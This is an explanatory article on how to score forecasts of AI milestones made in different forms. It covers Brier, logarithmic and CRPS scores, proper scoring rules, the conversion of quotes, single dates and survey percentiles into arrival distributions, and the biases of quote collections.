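# Scoring AI forecasts that were made in different forms, at different times and over different horizons

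## What a forecast must contain before it can be scored

Forecasts of AI progress are claims about when, or whether, AI systems will reach some stated achievement, such as a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A milestone is an achievement that people can date once it occurs. Researchers have predicted milestones in interviews and surveys, traders have bet on them, and users of forecasting websites have given them probabilities. To find out who predicted well, we need a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace such rules to meteorology, where Glenn Brier in 1950 sought a way to grade probability forecasts that forecasters could not game by being dishonest. Economists and psychologists later adopted the idea.

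A scoring rule compares probabilities with outcomes. A remark such as "we are a few years away" contains neither, so someone has to supply both before it can be scored.

### The five parts

A scorable forecast has an event, a deadline, a probability, a date of issue and a rule for deciding the outcome. This imaginary forecast has all five: "On 1 January 2026, I give a 30% probability that by 31 December 2028 a novel that an AI system wrote without human help will appear on the New York Times fiction bestseller list, going by the printed list and the publisher's statement of authorship."

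An analyst uses the event, the deadline and the outcome rule to record the outcome as 1 or 0, then compares the forecast probability with it. The date of issue fixes the horizon (the time between the making of the forecast and the date it is about) and the information set (what the forecaster could have known). The date of issue is easy to get wrong. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize and restricted the results to January–September of that year. The search engine returned a page dated 14 January that already mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Their concern is with testing language models on past questions, but anyone who collects old predictions from the web runs the same risk, because the text on a page can be newer than its date.

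Many older forecasts lack a usable outcome rule. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review published by Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) set out to study the track record of forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. The first obstacle he lists is that forecasters often stated them too imprecisely for anyone to judge. He gives the example of a 1983 forecast that "large corporate farms" with absentee owners would not account for a "significant number" of farms by 2000. Nobody can judge whether it came true without knowing what counted as "large" or "significant".

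Wording that sounds precise can still be ambiguous. Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet that depended on the meaning of "regularly" selling something and of "restaurant". The outcome was still unclear near the end of 2021, and an arbiter had to settle it. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, documentation from the forecasting company FutureSearch, lists at least three readings of the question "Will Waymo expand to London?" Expansion could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which would settle the question months apart.

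Metaculus, a large forecasting website, offers a test in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* that it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. One question that does not easily pass is whether an AI will exhibit a goal "not supplied by its human creators", because even a clairvoyant would not know what to look for. Metaculus suggests replacing such a question with several narrower ones that a clairvoyant could answer.

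### One forecast in five forms

Few people state all five parts unprompted. Suppose a researcher, Ruth, has a settled view on the AI bestseller. The table shows how that view might reach the public. In the market row, traders who share her view have set the price.

| Form | What the public sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | "AI will be writing bestsellers before long." | Deadline, probability and outcome rule; the event is vague, and the date of issue is known only if the interview has one |
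| Single date | "An AI will write a bestseller in 2029." | Probability, outcome rule, and whether 2029 is her middle guess, her most likely year or her latest |
| Survey percentiles | 10% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2029, 90% by the end of 2031 | Probabilities for every other date; the outcome rule, if the questionnaire describes the event in one line |
| Market price | A contract that pays one dollar if it happens by the end of 2028 trades at 30 cents | A stated probability, since a price is only what traders pay; all other deadlines |
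| Conditional statement | "If the cost of running AI models halves by the end of 2027, I give 60% to an AI bestseller by the end of 2028." | The probability of the condition, the forecast if it fails, and a rule for deciding whether it held |

A single date is easy to misread. When Ruth gives 2029 as her date, she means that the milestone is as likely as not to happen by the end of that year. A reader who takes her literally will conclude that she sees no chance of it happening by the end of 2028, when she gives that a 30% chance. To score her forecast, an analyst must choose a conversion rule, which turns a statement, date, percentile or price into a probability. Two analysts with different conversion rules can give the same forecast different scores.

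### The arrival distribution

Behind all five forms lies one object, the arrival distribution: for one milestone, the probability a forecaster gives to its having happened by each future date. Write it as F(s), where s is the date. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, use the same function at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology for forecasts of when a river will flood or a strong wind arrive. Ruth's looks like this:

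| By the end of | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes she is certain about 2032. If a forecaster thinks the milestone may never happen, their curve levels off below 100%.

The curve F gives the deadline probability, which is the probability of arrival by a given date. Ruth's curve is at 30% for the end of 2028 and 50% for the end of 2029. The probability of arrival during a period is the value at its end minus the value at its start, so Ruth gives 50% − 30% = 20% to arrival during 2029.

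The curve can never fall, because a milestone that has happened by 2028 has also happened by 2030. People who answer one deadline at a time sometimes break this rule, which makes their probabilities incoherent. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) states that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower penalty whatever the outcome, under any proper scoring rule (defined below). Suppose someone gives 40% to 2028 and 30% to 2030, and the penalty is squared error. Giving 35% to both would lower the total penalty from 0.25 to 0.245 if the milestone arrives after 2030, from 0.65 to 0.545 if it arrives between the two deadlines, and from 0.85 to 0.845 if it arrives before both.

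### Scoring a single deadline

Let p be the deadline probability and let y be 1 if the milestone happened by the deadline and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is

Brier = (p − y)²

and lower is better. Ruth gave 30% to the end of 2028. If no AI bestseller has appeared by then, she scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. If one has, she scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

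Log = −ln(p) if y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0.

Lower scores are better here too. Ruth scores −ln(0.7) = 0.36 if the deadline passes without the milestone and −ln(0.3) = 1.20 if the milestone arrives in time.

Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for extreme probabilities. A Brier score can never exceed 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic score. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, called this "capital punishment". The forecaster's average stays infinite, however good their later forecasts are.

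The choice of scoring rule can change a ranking. For example, two forecasters predict ten milestones with the same deadline. Forecaster A puts 99% on one outcome for each and is wrong once, while forecaster B puts 80% on each of the same outcomes. Lower scores are better, so A wins narrowly on the average Brier score, with 0.098 to B's 0.100, but B wins clearly on the average logarithmic score, with 0.36 to A's 0.47. Waghmare and Ziegel note that sound scoring rules can disagree about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data, so an analyst has to choose a rule that suits the purpose. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

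### Propriety, and a score that lacks it

Both formulas are proper scoring rules. A score is proper if a forecaster who believes p gets the best expected score by reporting p, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If Ruth believes p and reports x, her expected score is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero when her report x equals her belief p and positive otherwise, so she gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting what she believes. If p = 0.3, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 30%, 0.25 if she reports 50% and 0.30 if she reports 0%.

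The linear score seems just as natural. It pays the forecaster the probability given to what happened, so higher is better: Ruth gets 0.3 if the milestone happens in time and 0.7 if it does not. An honest report earns her, on average,

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58.

If she reports 0% instead, she scores 0 when the milestone happens and 1 when it does not, so her expected score is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.70. Her expected score for any report x is 0.7 − 0.4x, which is highest when x is 0, so a forecaster who believes 30% does best by reporting 0%. Anyone whose belief is above 50% does best by reporting 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives a similar example about weather, in which a forecaster who believes 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain has an expected score of 0.54 for reporting those probabilities and 0.70 for reporting that sun is certain.

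The scoring rule needs to be proper even if forecasters aren't trying to maximize their scores, because an improper rule makes the ranking less trustworthy even when everyone is sincere. A researcher who talks to a journalist about AI is not trying to maximize a Brier score and may have other incentives. In the discussion at Tetlock's class, the political scientist Robert Axelrod remarked that it's fine to say 95% and be right, but people who say 100% and are right become the ones everyone consults. A scoring rule applied afterwards cannot undo that incentive.

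Taggart and colleagues show in a simulation that the linear score can rank a worse forecaster first. They generated 10,000 products whose time to failure, in months, was the sum of three random delays, and told two forecasters the exact lengths of the first two. One forecaster used the correct distribution for the third delay. The other assumed that this delay was half as long on average, and so issued distributions that were too early and too narrow. The logarithmic score ranked the correct forecaster first (0.99 against 1.29). The linear score, with its sign reversed so that lower is better, ranked the mistaken forecaster first (−0.67 against −0.50). An analyst who used the linear score to compare AI forecasters would tend to favour the overconfident ones.

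### Scoring the whole distribution

A Brier score at one deadline ignores most of what Ruth believes. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier score over all possible deadlines. If the milestone arrives at date t,

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds

where 1{s ≥ t} equals 0 before the arrival and 1 from then on. Lower is better.

Suppose the AI bestseller appears on 31 December 2029 and Ruth's curve steps up on the last day of each year, as in her table. During 2027 her curve is at 10% and the milestone has not happened, so the target is 0 and the year adds 0.1² = 0.01. The next two years add 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.3² = 0.09. Once the bestseller appears, the target is 1, so 2030 adds (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, 2031 adds 0.09 and 2032 adds 0.01. The total is 0.49 years; the unit is years because the sum runs over time.

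That unit makes single dates and full distributions comparable. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that CRPS reduces to the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one value. A forecaster certain of 2031 would score 2 years, and one certain of 2029 would score 0. Judging Ruth's 0.49 requires comparing it with the score of a simple baseline. If a milestone has not arrived by the day of scoring, t is unknown and the formula needs changing.

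The logarithmic score also extends to whole distributions. For a forecast in yearly steps, it is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the year of arrival, which for Ruth is −ln(0.2) = 1.61. It ignores how close the rest of the probability was to that year. Suppose two forecasters both put 20% on the end of 2029, but one puts the remaining 80% on the end of 2030 and the other puts it on the end of 2050. If the milestone arrives at the end of 2029, both score 1.61, but their CRPS values are 0.64 years and 13.44 years. CRPS is often the more natural choice for milestones, since people usually regard an error of one year as better than an error of twenty-one. The logarithmic score is still useful for measuring how much probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

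### The same outcome rule for everyone

All these calculations use the arrival date, which depends on the outcome rule. The assumption throughout is therefore that analysts judge all forecasts of a milestone by the same rule. A looser rule, such as one that allows human editors to rework the AI's novel, can only move the arrival earlier, and a stricter one can only move it later. Either shift changes the outcome, recorded as 1 or 0, at every deadline between the old and new arrival dates. If a looser rule moved the arrival to the end of 2028, then with the same forecasts, Ruth's Brier score for that deadline would rise from 0.09 to 0.49 and her CRPS from 0.49 to 0.89 years, while a forecaster who had expected the milestone sooner would score better.

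## Turning quotes and single dates into probabilities

Suppose a researcher says in January 2021 that human-level AI is "ten years away", and an analyst wants to score the remark in July 2026, 5.5 years later. The Brier score requires a probability that human-level AI would arrive by that day, which the researcher never gave. The analyst has to derive one by deciding what kind of date "ten years" is and how widely the researcher's probability spreads around it.

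### What kind of date it is

A forecaster can summarize one arrival distribution with several different dates. Suppose her distribution for the waiting time is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The log-spread is the standard deviation of that bell curve. If her median is ten years and her log-spread is 1, her most likely date is 3.7 years away, her mean is 16.5 years away, and she is 90% confident of arrival within 36 years. She could accurately report her beliefs with any of these numbers, as long as she said which one it was.

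Analysts usually treat a date given without a probability as the forecaster's median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* charts two forecasters' past statements and, unless a statement says otherwise, places the median halfway through the year named, so "2030" becomes 2030.5. Some forecasters do seem to mean their median when they give a single date. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg gives a 50% chance by 2028 to an AI agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. It also reports that he thinks such an agent could arrive in roughly two years, which is close to the same forecast without the probability.

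The date in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that AI Futures Project published in 2025, is the best-known example of a date that was not a median. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of its co-authors, explains that the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, moved to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. An analyst who treats 2027 as the team's median will therefore date every member's forecast too early.

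There is less evidence that people who give a single date are giving their mean. *2025 in AI predictions*, the latest of Jessica Taylor's yearly collections, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying of the remaining problems, "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me." He may not have meant an arithmetic mean. This reading is also doubtful because anyone who gives even a 1% chance to "never" has an infinite mean. Their median is still finite if they give the milestone more than a 50% chance of ever arriving.

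Many of the dates are deadlines, not medians. In Taylor's collection, Elon Musk says that digital superintelligence may arrive in 2025 and otherwise "next year for sure", and David Patterson sees "zero chance" that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not arrive by the end of 2026. Coding these dates as medians would record near-certainty as a 50% chance. Andrew Critch gives a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, so his median is before the end of 2028. Other dates are lower limits, as when Bindu Reddy says that AGI is "at least 18 months away".

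The preposition is often the best clue to what a date means. "By" and "within" suggest a deadline, while "in about" suggests a central estimate. The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses "NET 2030" (no earlier than 2030) to mean that something will not happen before 2030, and "BY 2030" to mean that it will happen by then. These labels make the meaning of the date clear, but they don't show how confident he is.

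### What "likely" and "could" are worth

Hedges suggest a probability, but people disagree about which one. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled that he and his colleagues had agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". When he later asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If the event does not happen, a 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 and an 80% forecast gets 0.64.

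Defining probability words does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%. In a 2009 experiment, Budescu, Broomell and Por found that readers of its reports gave such words probabilities closer to 50% than the official definitions, and that these probabilities varied with the readers' views on climate change. AI forecasters have no shared definitions. In Taylor's collection, Aidan McLau calls it "likely (p=.6)" that an OpenAI model will solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025, a probability below the panel's threshold for "likely".

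A hedged prediction with a date gives at best one point on the arrival distribution. "Likely by 2030" puts the deadline probability for 2030 above 50%, so the median is earlier than 2030. "Could" commits the forecaster only to a probability above zero, as when the careers organisation 80,000 Hours writes that by 2028 "we could reach" models with beyond-human reasoning abilities. An analyst would do better to leave that statement out than to code it as a 50% forecast, which would be mostly invented.

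Two hedged dates in one sentence can be enough to sketch a rough probability curve. The journalist Kevin Roose expects an AI company to claim that it has built AGI "probably in 2026 or 2027, but possibly as soon as this year", meaning 2025. That puts his probability above 50% by the end of 2027 and well below 50% at the end of 2025. Any more exact number comes from the analyst, who should use the same number for a given word across all forecasters and check whether different numbers would change the results.

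### The analyst supplies the spread

Suppose the analyst reads "ten years away" as a median. That fixes only one point of the arrival distribution, a 50% chance of arrival within ten years. To get a probability at 5.5 years, the analyst must choose a shape for the distribution.

The simplest choice is a step function, which is at 0% until the tenth year and at 100% from then on. It takes the researcher to be certain of the date. A lognormal curve with median m and log-spread σ gives

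F(s) = Φ(ln(s/m) / σ)

where s is the waiting time and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Here ln(5.5/10) = −0.598. With σ = 0.5 the probability is Φ(−1.196), or 12%, and with σ = 1 it is Φ(−0.598), or 27%. A third option is a constant yearly hazard, which means that the milestone has the same chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. A median of ten years requires a chance of 6.7% a year, and the probability at 5.5 years is 1 − 2^(−0.55), or 32%.

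| Shape (median ten years) | Probability at 5.5 years | Brier if not arrived | Brier if arrived | Log score if arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step function | 0% | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| Lognormal, log-spread 0.5 | 12% | 0.01 | 0.78 | 2.15 |
| Lognormal, log-spread 1 | 27% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| Constant yearly hazard | 32% | 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.15 |

All four rows describe the same three-word quote. Before ten years, a narrow spread gives the researcher a better score if the milestone hasn't been reached, and a wide spread does if it has. At ten years the spread makes no difference for the last three shapes, which all give 50%. By twenty years the order has reversed, with the narrower lognormal giving 92%, the wider one 76% and the constant hazard 75%.

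How we interpret a quote can matter more than the spread we choose. The next table keeps "ten years" and the scoring date fixed and changes only the interpretation of what the researcher meant.

| "Ten years" is the forecaster's | Log-spread 0.5 | Log-spread 1 | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely date | 4% | 6% | Impossible |
| Median | 12% | 27% | 32% |
| Mean | 17% | 46% | 42% |
| Deadline, held with 90% confidence | 53% | 75% | 72% |

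If the hazard is constant, the most likely date for an event is always the present, so a forecaster whose most likely date is ten years away cannot believe the hazard is constant.

The forecaster's own words are the first evidence for choosing a spread, but they are rarely enough to decide it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave "five to twenty" years for AI that learns as well as a person. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of that range is ten years. A lognormal with that median and a log-spread of 0.5 puts 83% of its probability between five and twenty years, while one with a log-spread of 1 puts 51% there. Both fit the quote, because he did not say how sure he was of the range.

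A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post of forecasts from the Samotsvety forecasting group, defends the lognormal shape by arguing that the true number of years is as likely to be double the forecast as half of it. This supports symmetry on a logarithmic scale but doesn't determine how wide the curve should be. A contributor to *Forecasting Thread*, a discussion of AI timelines, used a much wider curve. The contributor counted the years since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, and applied a heuristic that gives AI a 50% chance of taking at least as long again. This gave quartiles of 21, 64 and 192 years. A lognormal with the same ratio between its quartiles has a log-spread of 1.63, and would turn a forecast of "ten years" into a 36% probability that the event happens within 5.5 years.

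In other fields, an analyst might use past errors to estimate how much spread to put around a single date. Forecasting of human-level AI lacks the resolved forecasts needed for calibration, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked. Forecasts of smaller milestones have resolved, but using their errors assumes that people misjudge the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as they misjudge next year's benchmark scores. In practice, the best an analyst can do is give every forecaster the same spread at a given horizon, unless a quote gives more detail, and report the scores under several different spreads.

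### How collectors have coded AI predictions

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that AI Impacts, a project that studies AI timelines, counted around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018. Collections coded by hand from public statements are much smaller.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first large attempt to turn such predictions into single dates. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single "median" year. He used the 50% year if the prediction gave one, the midpoint of a range, rounded down, and the median expert's answer for a survey. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that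 date uncorrected. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement, because they could mean a range with a midpoint of fifteen years or an end date of thirty.

Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions they labelled expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they labelled non-expert. They found little support for the folk theory that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The midpoint rule could produce some of the clustering around twenty years, because "within forty years" becomes twenty when it is coded as a range.

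They also compared these predictions with 15 "failed" ones, whose dates had passed without human-level AI, and found a similar pattern. But those predictions failed only if their dates were deadlines, so calling them failures changes how the dates are read partway through the analysis. If a date was the forecaster's median, the forecaster gave a 50% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by then, and gets a Brier score of 0.25 when that date passes without it.

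The paper's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts make similar predictions, rested on a spreadsheet mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used to identify experts recorded how each prediction was justified. "Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert had given no further reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. Five people, including Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was an error. Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by field. In that version, 54% of researchers working specifically on AGI put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people outside AI and futurism. He called the data "incredibly sparse".

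That edited version is AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Its editors removed survey summaries, duplicates, repeat predictions by one person within ten years and entries that were not about general AI, then added a few predictions they knew of, for a total of 65. They also recorded two years for each prediction instead of a single median. The "minimum probable year" is the earliest year by which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not to have arrived, and the "maximum improbable year" is the latest year by which it implies that AI is less likely than not to have arrived. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives a maximum improbable year of 2080 and no minimum probable year.

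| Coding rule | Median of the coded years | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sotala's single year, original data | 2030 | 2040 |
| The same rule, edited data | 2030 | 2046 |
| Minimum probable year, edited data | 2037 | 2067 |
| Maximum improbable year, edited data | 2033 | 2067 |

Changing the rule moved the median by three to seven years, but removing and adding entries did not move it. A few extreme dates dominate the means.

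AI Impacts' rule has the advantage of assuming less. A minimum probable year means that F, the arrival distribution, is above 50% at that date, and a maximum improbable year means that F is below 50%. These are inequalities, so they don't require an assumed spread. If someone says "not by 2080", their probability is also below 50% for every earlier deadline, because F never decreases. Their Brier score at any deadline up to 2080 is below 0.25 if the milestone has not arrived by then and above 0.25 if it has. The disadvantage is that the rule can't rank two people on the same side of 50%.

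The rule can still give misleading dates. AI Impacts notes that someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a minimum probable year of 3000, even if they expect AI within decades. It adds that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably express similar views, though Armstrong's midpoint rule could code them fifty years apart.

Taylor instead checks statements one at a time. As she explains in *2023 in AI predictions*, when she finds a prediction she sets an email reminder for its date and judges it then. She files ranges under their last year, so Sutskever's "five to twenty" years, from 2025, appears under 2045, whereas the midpoint rule would give 2037. The last year is sensible for a reminder but wrong as a central estimate. One person in the 2023 edition complains that when she says "between 0 and 5 years", people keep hearing "5 years".

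Her latest edition evaluates 12 predictions about 2025. One was correct. The AI critic Gary Marcus had said that no single system would solve more than four of a list of tasks by the end of the year. She judged one partly correct and the other ten false, mostly false or likely false. Most of these ten overestimated AI, but one was her own prediction, which underestimated language models.

A true-or-false verdict treats every statement as if the speaker had been certain. McLau's 60% forecast and Musk's claim that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025 both count as misses. McLau's Brier score is 0.36, while a forecaster who had been certain would score 1. Musk's score depends on the probability assigned to "probably".

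### Notable quotes are a selected sample

Taylor describes her collection as a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. Readers of the 2023 edition had objected that short timelines dominated it. She replied that specific, falsifiable predictions of long timelines were harder to find, and she added some. One reader answered that many experts put the chance of AGI by 2027 at less than 1%, and that this was as falsifiable as anything on the list. The reader had a point, because a scoring rule can be applied to a forecast that nothing much will happen by 2027, although few people repeat such forecasts.

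AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* names two sources of bias towards early dates: optimists are more likely to become experts in AI, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. The editors of the MIRI dataset tried to measure the gap between public statements and surveys of similar people. The median date was 2062 in a set of interviews with AI researchers, against 2051 in AI researchers' public statements. For AGI researchers, the same interviews gave a slightly earlier median than public statements, 2031 against 2033. Across seven comparisons, the surveys tended to give dates something like a decade later, but this is a rough estimate because the groups were small and not closely matched.

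No conversion rule can correct for this, because the missing forecasts never enter the calculation. A collection of bold quotes makes AI researchers look prescient if a milestone arrives early and foolish if it arrives late. A better method is to choose the people first and then include every dated statement each of them made. Brooks comes close to this with his own forecasts. He published a list with dates and promised to review it every year until 2050, though he chose which forecasts went on it.

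### Scoring the date as a date

An analyst can avoid choosing a spread by comparing the predicted date with the actual one. This gives an error in years, which is easy to understand.

The way to measure the error depends on what the date was. Absolute error, the number of years between prediction and arrival, suits a median. Suppose a forecaster considers naming a date one day later. The change adds a day to her error if the milestone arrives before the date, and removes a day if it arrives after. She gains by moving later as long as "after" is more probable, and stops when the two are equal, which is at her median. Squared error suits a mean, because the expected squared error of a date x is

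variance + (x − mean)²

and the second term is zero only when x is the mean. Squaring also gives large misses great influence: one forecast that is wrong by a century adds as much as a hundred forecasts that are wrong by a decade.

A forecast that a milestone will arrive by a deadline with 90% confidence needs an asymmetric penalty called quantile loss. The penalty is 0.9 for each year the milestone arrives after the deadline and 0.1 for each year it arrives before.

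No measure is suitable in general for scoring a most likely date. Taggart and colleagues cite a 2014 proof that no scoring function makes naming the most likely value the best strategy for every distribution. An analyst can count how often forecasters name the exact calendar year, which rewards naming the most likely year. But a miss of one year then counts the same as a miss of fifty, and counting by month or decade could reward a different date.

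Using the wrong measure can reverse a ranking. In a simulation of product failures, Taggart and colleagues compared a forecaster whose distributions were correct with one whose distributions were too early and too narrow. When both reported their means, the correct forecaster had the higher absolute error (0.729 months to 0.706) but the lower squared error (0.987 to 1.229). When both reported their medians, the correct forecaster had the lower absolute error (0.686 months to 0.754).

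Scoring the date therefore means the scorer doesn't have to choose a spread but must still decide how to interpret the quote. The forecaster with a median of ten years and a log-spread of 1 could have said 3.7, 10, 16.5 or 36 years. If the milestone arrives after six years, her absolute error is 2.3, 4, 10.5 or 30 years, depending only on which summary she gave. Date scoring also ignores how confident she was, and it cannot be used until the milestone arrives.

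When it is unclear what the quotes mean, a reasonable default is to treat them all as medians and score them by absolute error. The analyst can then recode the quotes that say "by" or "within" as deadlines and check whether the ranking changes.

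## Turning survey answers into arrival distributions

A survey question can attach a probability to a date, so the analyst doesn't have to guess what kind of date the forecaster meant. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, 21% of the authors contacted from two leading conferences. The survey asked about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestseller, and about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each answer is one point on an arrival distribution, so the analyst still has to estimate the rest of the curve and combine the respondents' answers.

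### Two forms of the same question

The researchers asked about each task in two forms. In the fixed-probability form, participants estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-year form, they estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), each participant received a random subset of the questions, and at least 24 people answered questions about each task.

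Published accounts give different years for the fixed-year form. Grace and colleagues list 10, 25 and 50 years. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, quotes the task question with 10, 20 and 50. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports a successor survey from 2019, gives 10, 20 and 40 for high-level machine intelligence. Anyone scoring these answers should check the questionnaire first, because 30% within 20 years is a different forecast from 30% within 25.

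Either form gives three points on the arrival distribution F. If people were perfectly consistent, the points from both forms would lie on the same curve.

### From three points to a curve

Suppose a respondent gives a task a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, and the analyst wants to score the forecast at 5.5 years.

The crudest conversion rule rounds down to the last percentile the respondent has passed, which is 10%. A straight line between the two points gives

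10% + 40% × (5.5 − 3) / (10 − 3) = 24%.

A lognormal curve with its median at ten years and its 10% point at three years has a log-spread of ln(10/3) / 1.28 = 0.94, because 10% of the area under a standard bell curve lies below −1.28. The probability of arrival by 5.5 years is then Φ(ln(5.5/10) / 0.94) = Φ(−0.64), or 26%.

Grace and colleagues used a gamma curve, a flexible family of waiting-time distributions with two parameters. The shape parameter k sets how the chance of arrival changes over time, and the scale parameter θ stretches the curve along the time axis. With k = 1 the curve has a constant yearly hazard. With a larger k, the hazard starts low and rises. They chose k and θ for each respondent by least squares, which means minimizing

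(F(s₁) − p₁)² + (F(s₂) − p₂)² + (F(s₃) − p₃)²

where each s is a date and each p is the probability that goes with it. With only two points, a gamma curve can pass through both exactly. Here that takes a shape of about 1.9, and the curve is at 24% after 5.5 years.

| Conversion rule | Probability at 5.5 years | Brier if not met | Brier if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round down | 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
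| Straight line | 24% | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Gamma | 24% | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Lognormal | 26% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Rounding down is the outlier, and the choice among the other three hardly matters, though they differ more at later dates. For writing simple Python programs, the median answers were 3 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%. The gamma curve through the first two answers reaches 90% after 24 years, close to the stated 20, while the lognormal takes 33. A curve fitted to all three answers usually has to miss each one slightly.

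A gamma curve also always rises to 100% eventually. *Forecasting AI Progress* acknowledges that this misrepresents people who think a milestone may never happen. This matters little at short horizons, but it makes the far end of the curve unreliable.

### Combining the respondents

Analysts have combined the 2016 answers in at least three ways. Levermore took the median answer to each question, such as the median of everyone's 50% dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the probabilities at each date. *Forecasting AI Progress* also fitted individual curves, but then took the median shape and median scale parameters and drew one curve from them.

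Suppose three respondents all believe in a constant yearly hazard, with medians of 5, 10 and 80 years. Their probabilities of arrival within 5.5 years are 53%, 32% and 5%, which average 30%. Using the median parameters instead reproduces the middle respondent's curve, which gives 32%. By fifty years the gap is wider. The averaged curve has reached only 77%, because the third respondent is still doubtful, while the median-parameter curve has reached 97%. *Forecasting AI Progress* prefers median parameters because they are less sensitive to outliers and because earlier research found them more accurate. However, the combined curve can hide disagreement, which is often large. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up to follow expert opinion on AI. They found that disagreement between experts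 accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

The method can move a date by years. These are three published 50% dates for tasks in the 2016 survey:

| Task | Median answer, fixed-probability form | Averaged gamma curves | Median gamma parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 2049 | 2059 |

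Some of the gap between the first column and the others comes from the question form, because the gamma curves also use the fixed-year answers. The last two columns use the same survey but still differ by ten years for the bestseller.

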